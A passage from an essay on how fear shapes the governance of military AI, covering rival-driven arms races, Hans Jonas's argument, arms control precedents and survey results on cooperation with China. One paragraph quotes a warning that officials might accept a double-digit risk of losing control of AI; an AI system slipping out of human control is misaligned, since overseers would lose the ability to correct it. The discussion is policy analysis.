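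Fear of a rival can also lead a country to use a weapon. Scharre notes that in the First World War, Germany developed and used chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, take the opposite view. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can agree more easily on the evils they want to avoid than on the good they hope to achieve. Imagining a technology's worst consequences therefore helps a society see what it needs to protect. Kritski and Almeida fear that people will use autonomous weapons they cannot properly oversee, rather than that machines will decide to exterminate humanity. They believe this fear could build support for limits before the weapons become widespread.

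Nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention are cited as examples of agreements that followed fear of extreme danger. The convention is a poor example, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing it. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is a better one, because the danger of fallout was easy to understand and people in different countries feared it, but the ban left existing nuclear weapons in place.

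Officials can fear both a dangerous technology and a dangerous rival, and they cannot decide which is worse from fear alone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Schmidt had also chaired the commission that warned against delay, so he has publicly argued that both fears are justified.

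In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the warning that made Americans less willing to invest in military AI did not make them more willing to cooperate with China. Kritski and Almeida's argument requires fear to increase cooperation between rivals as well, because shared oversight depends on it.
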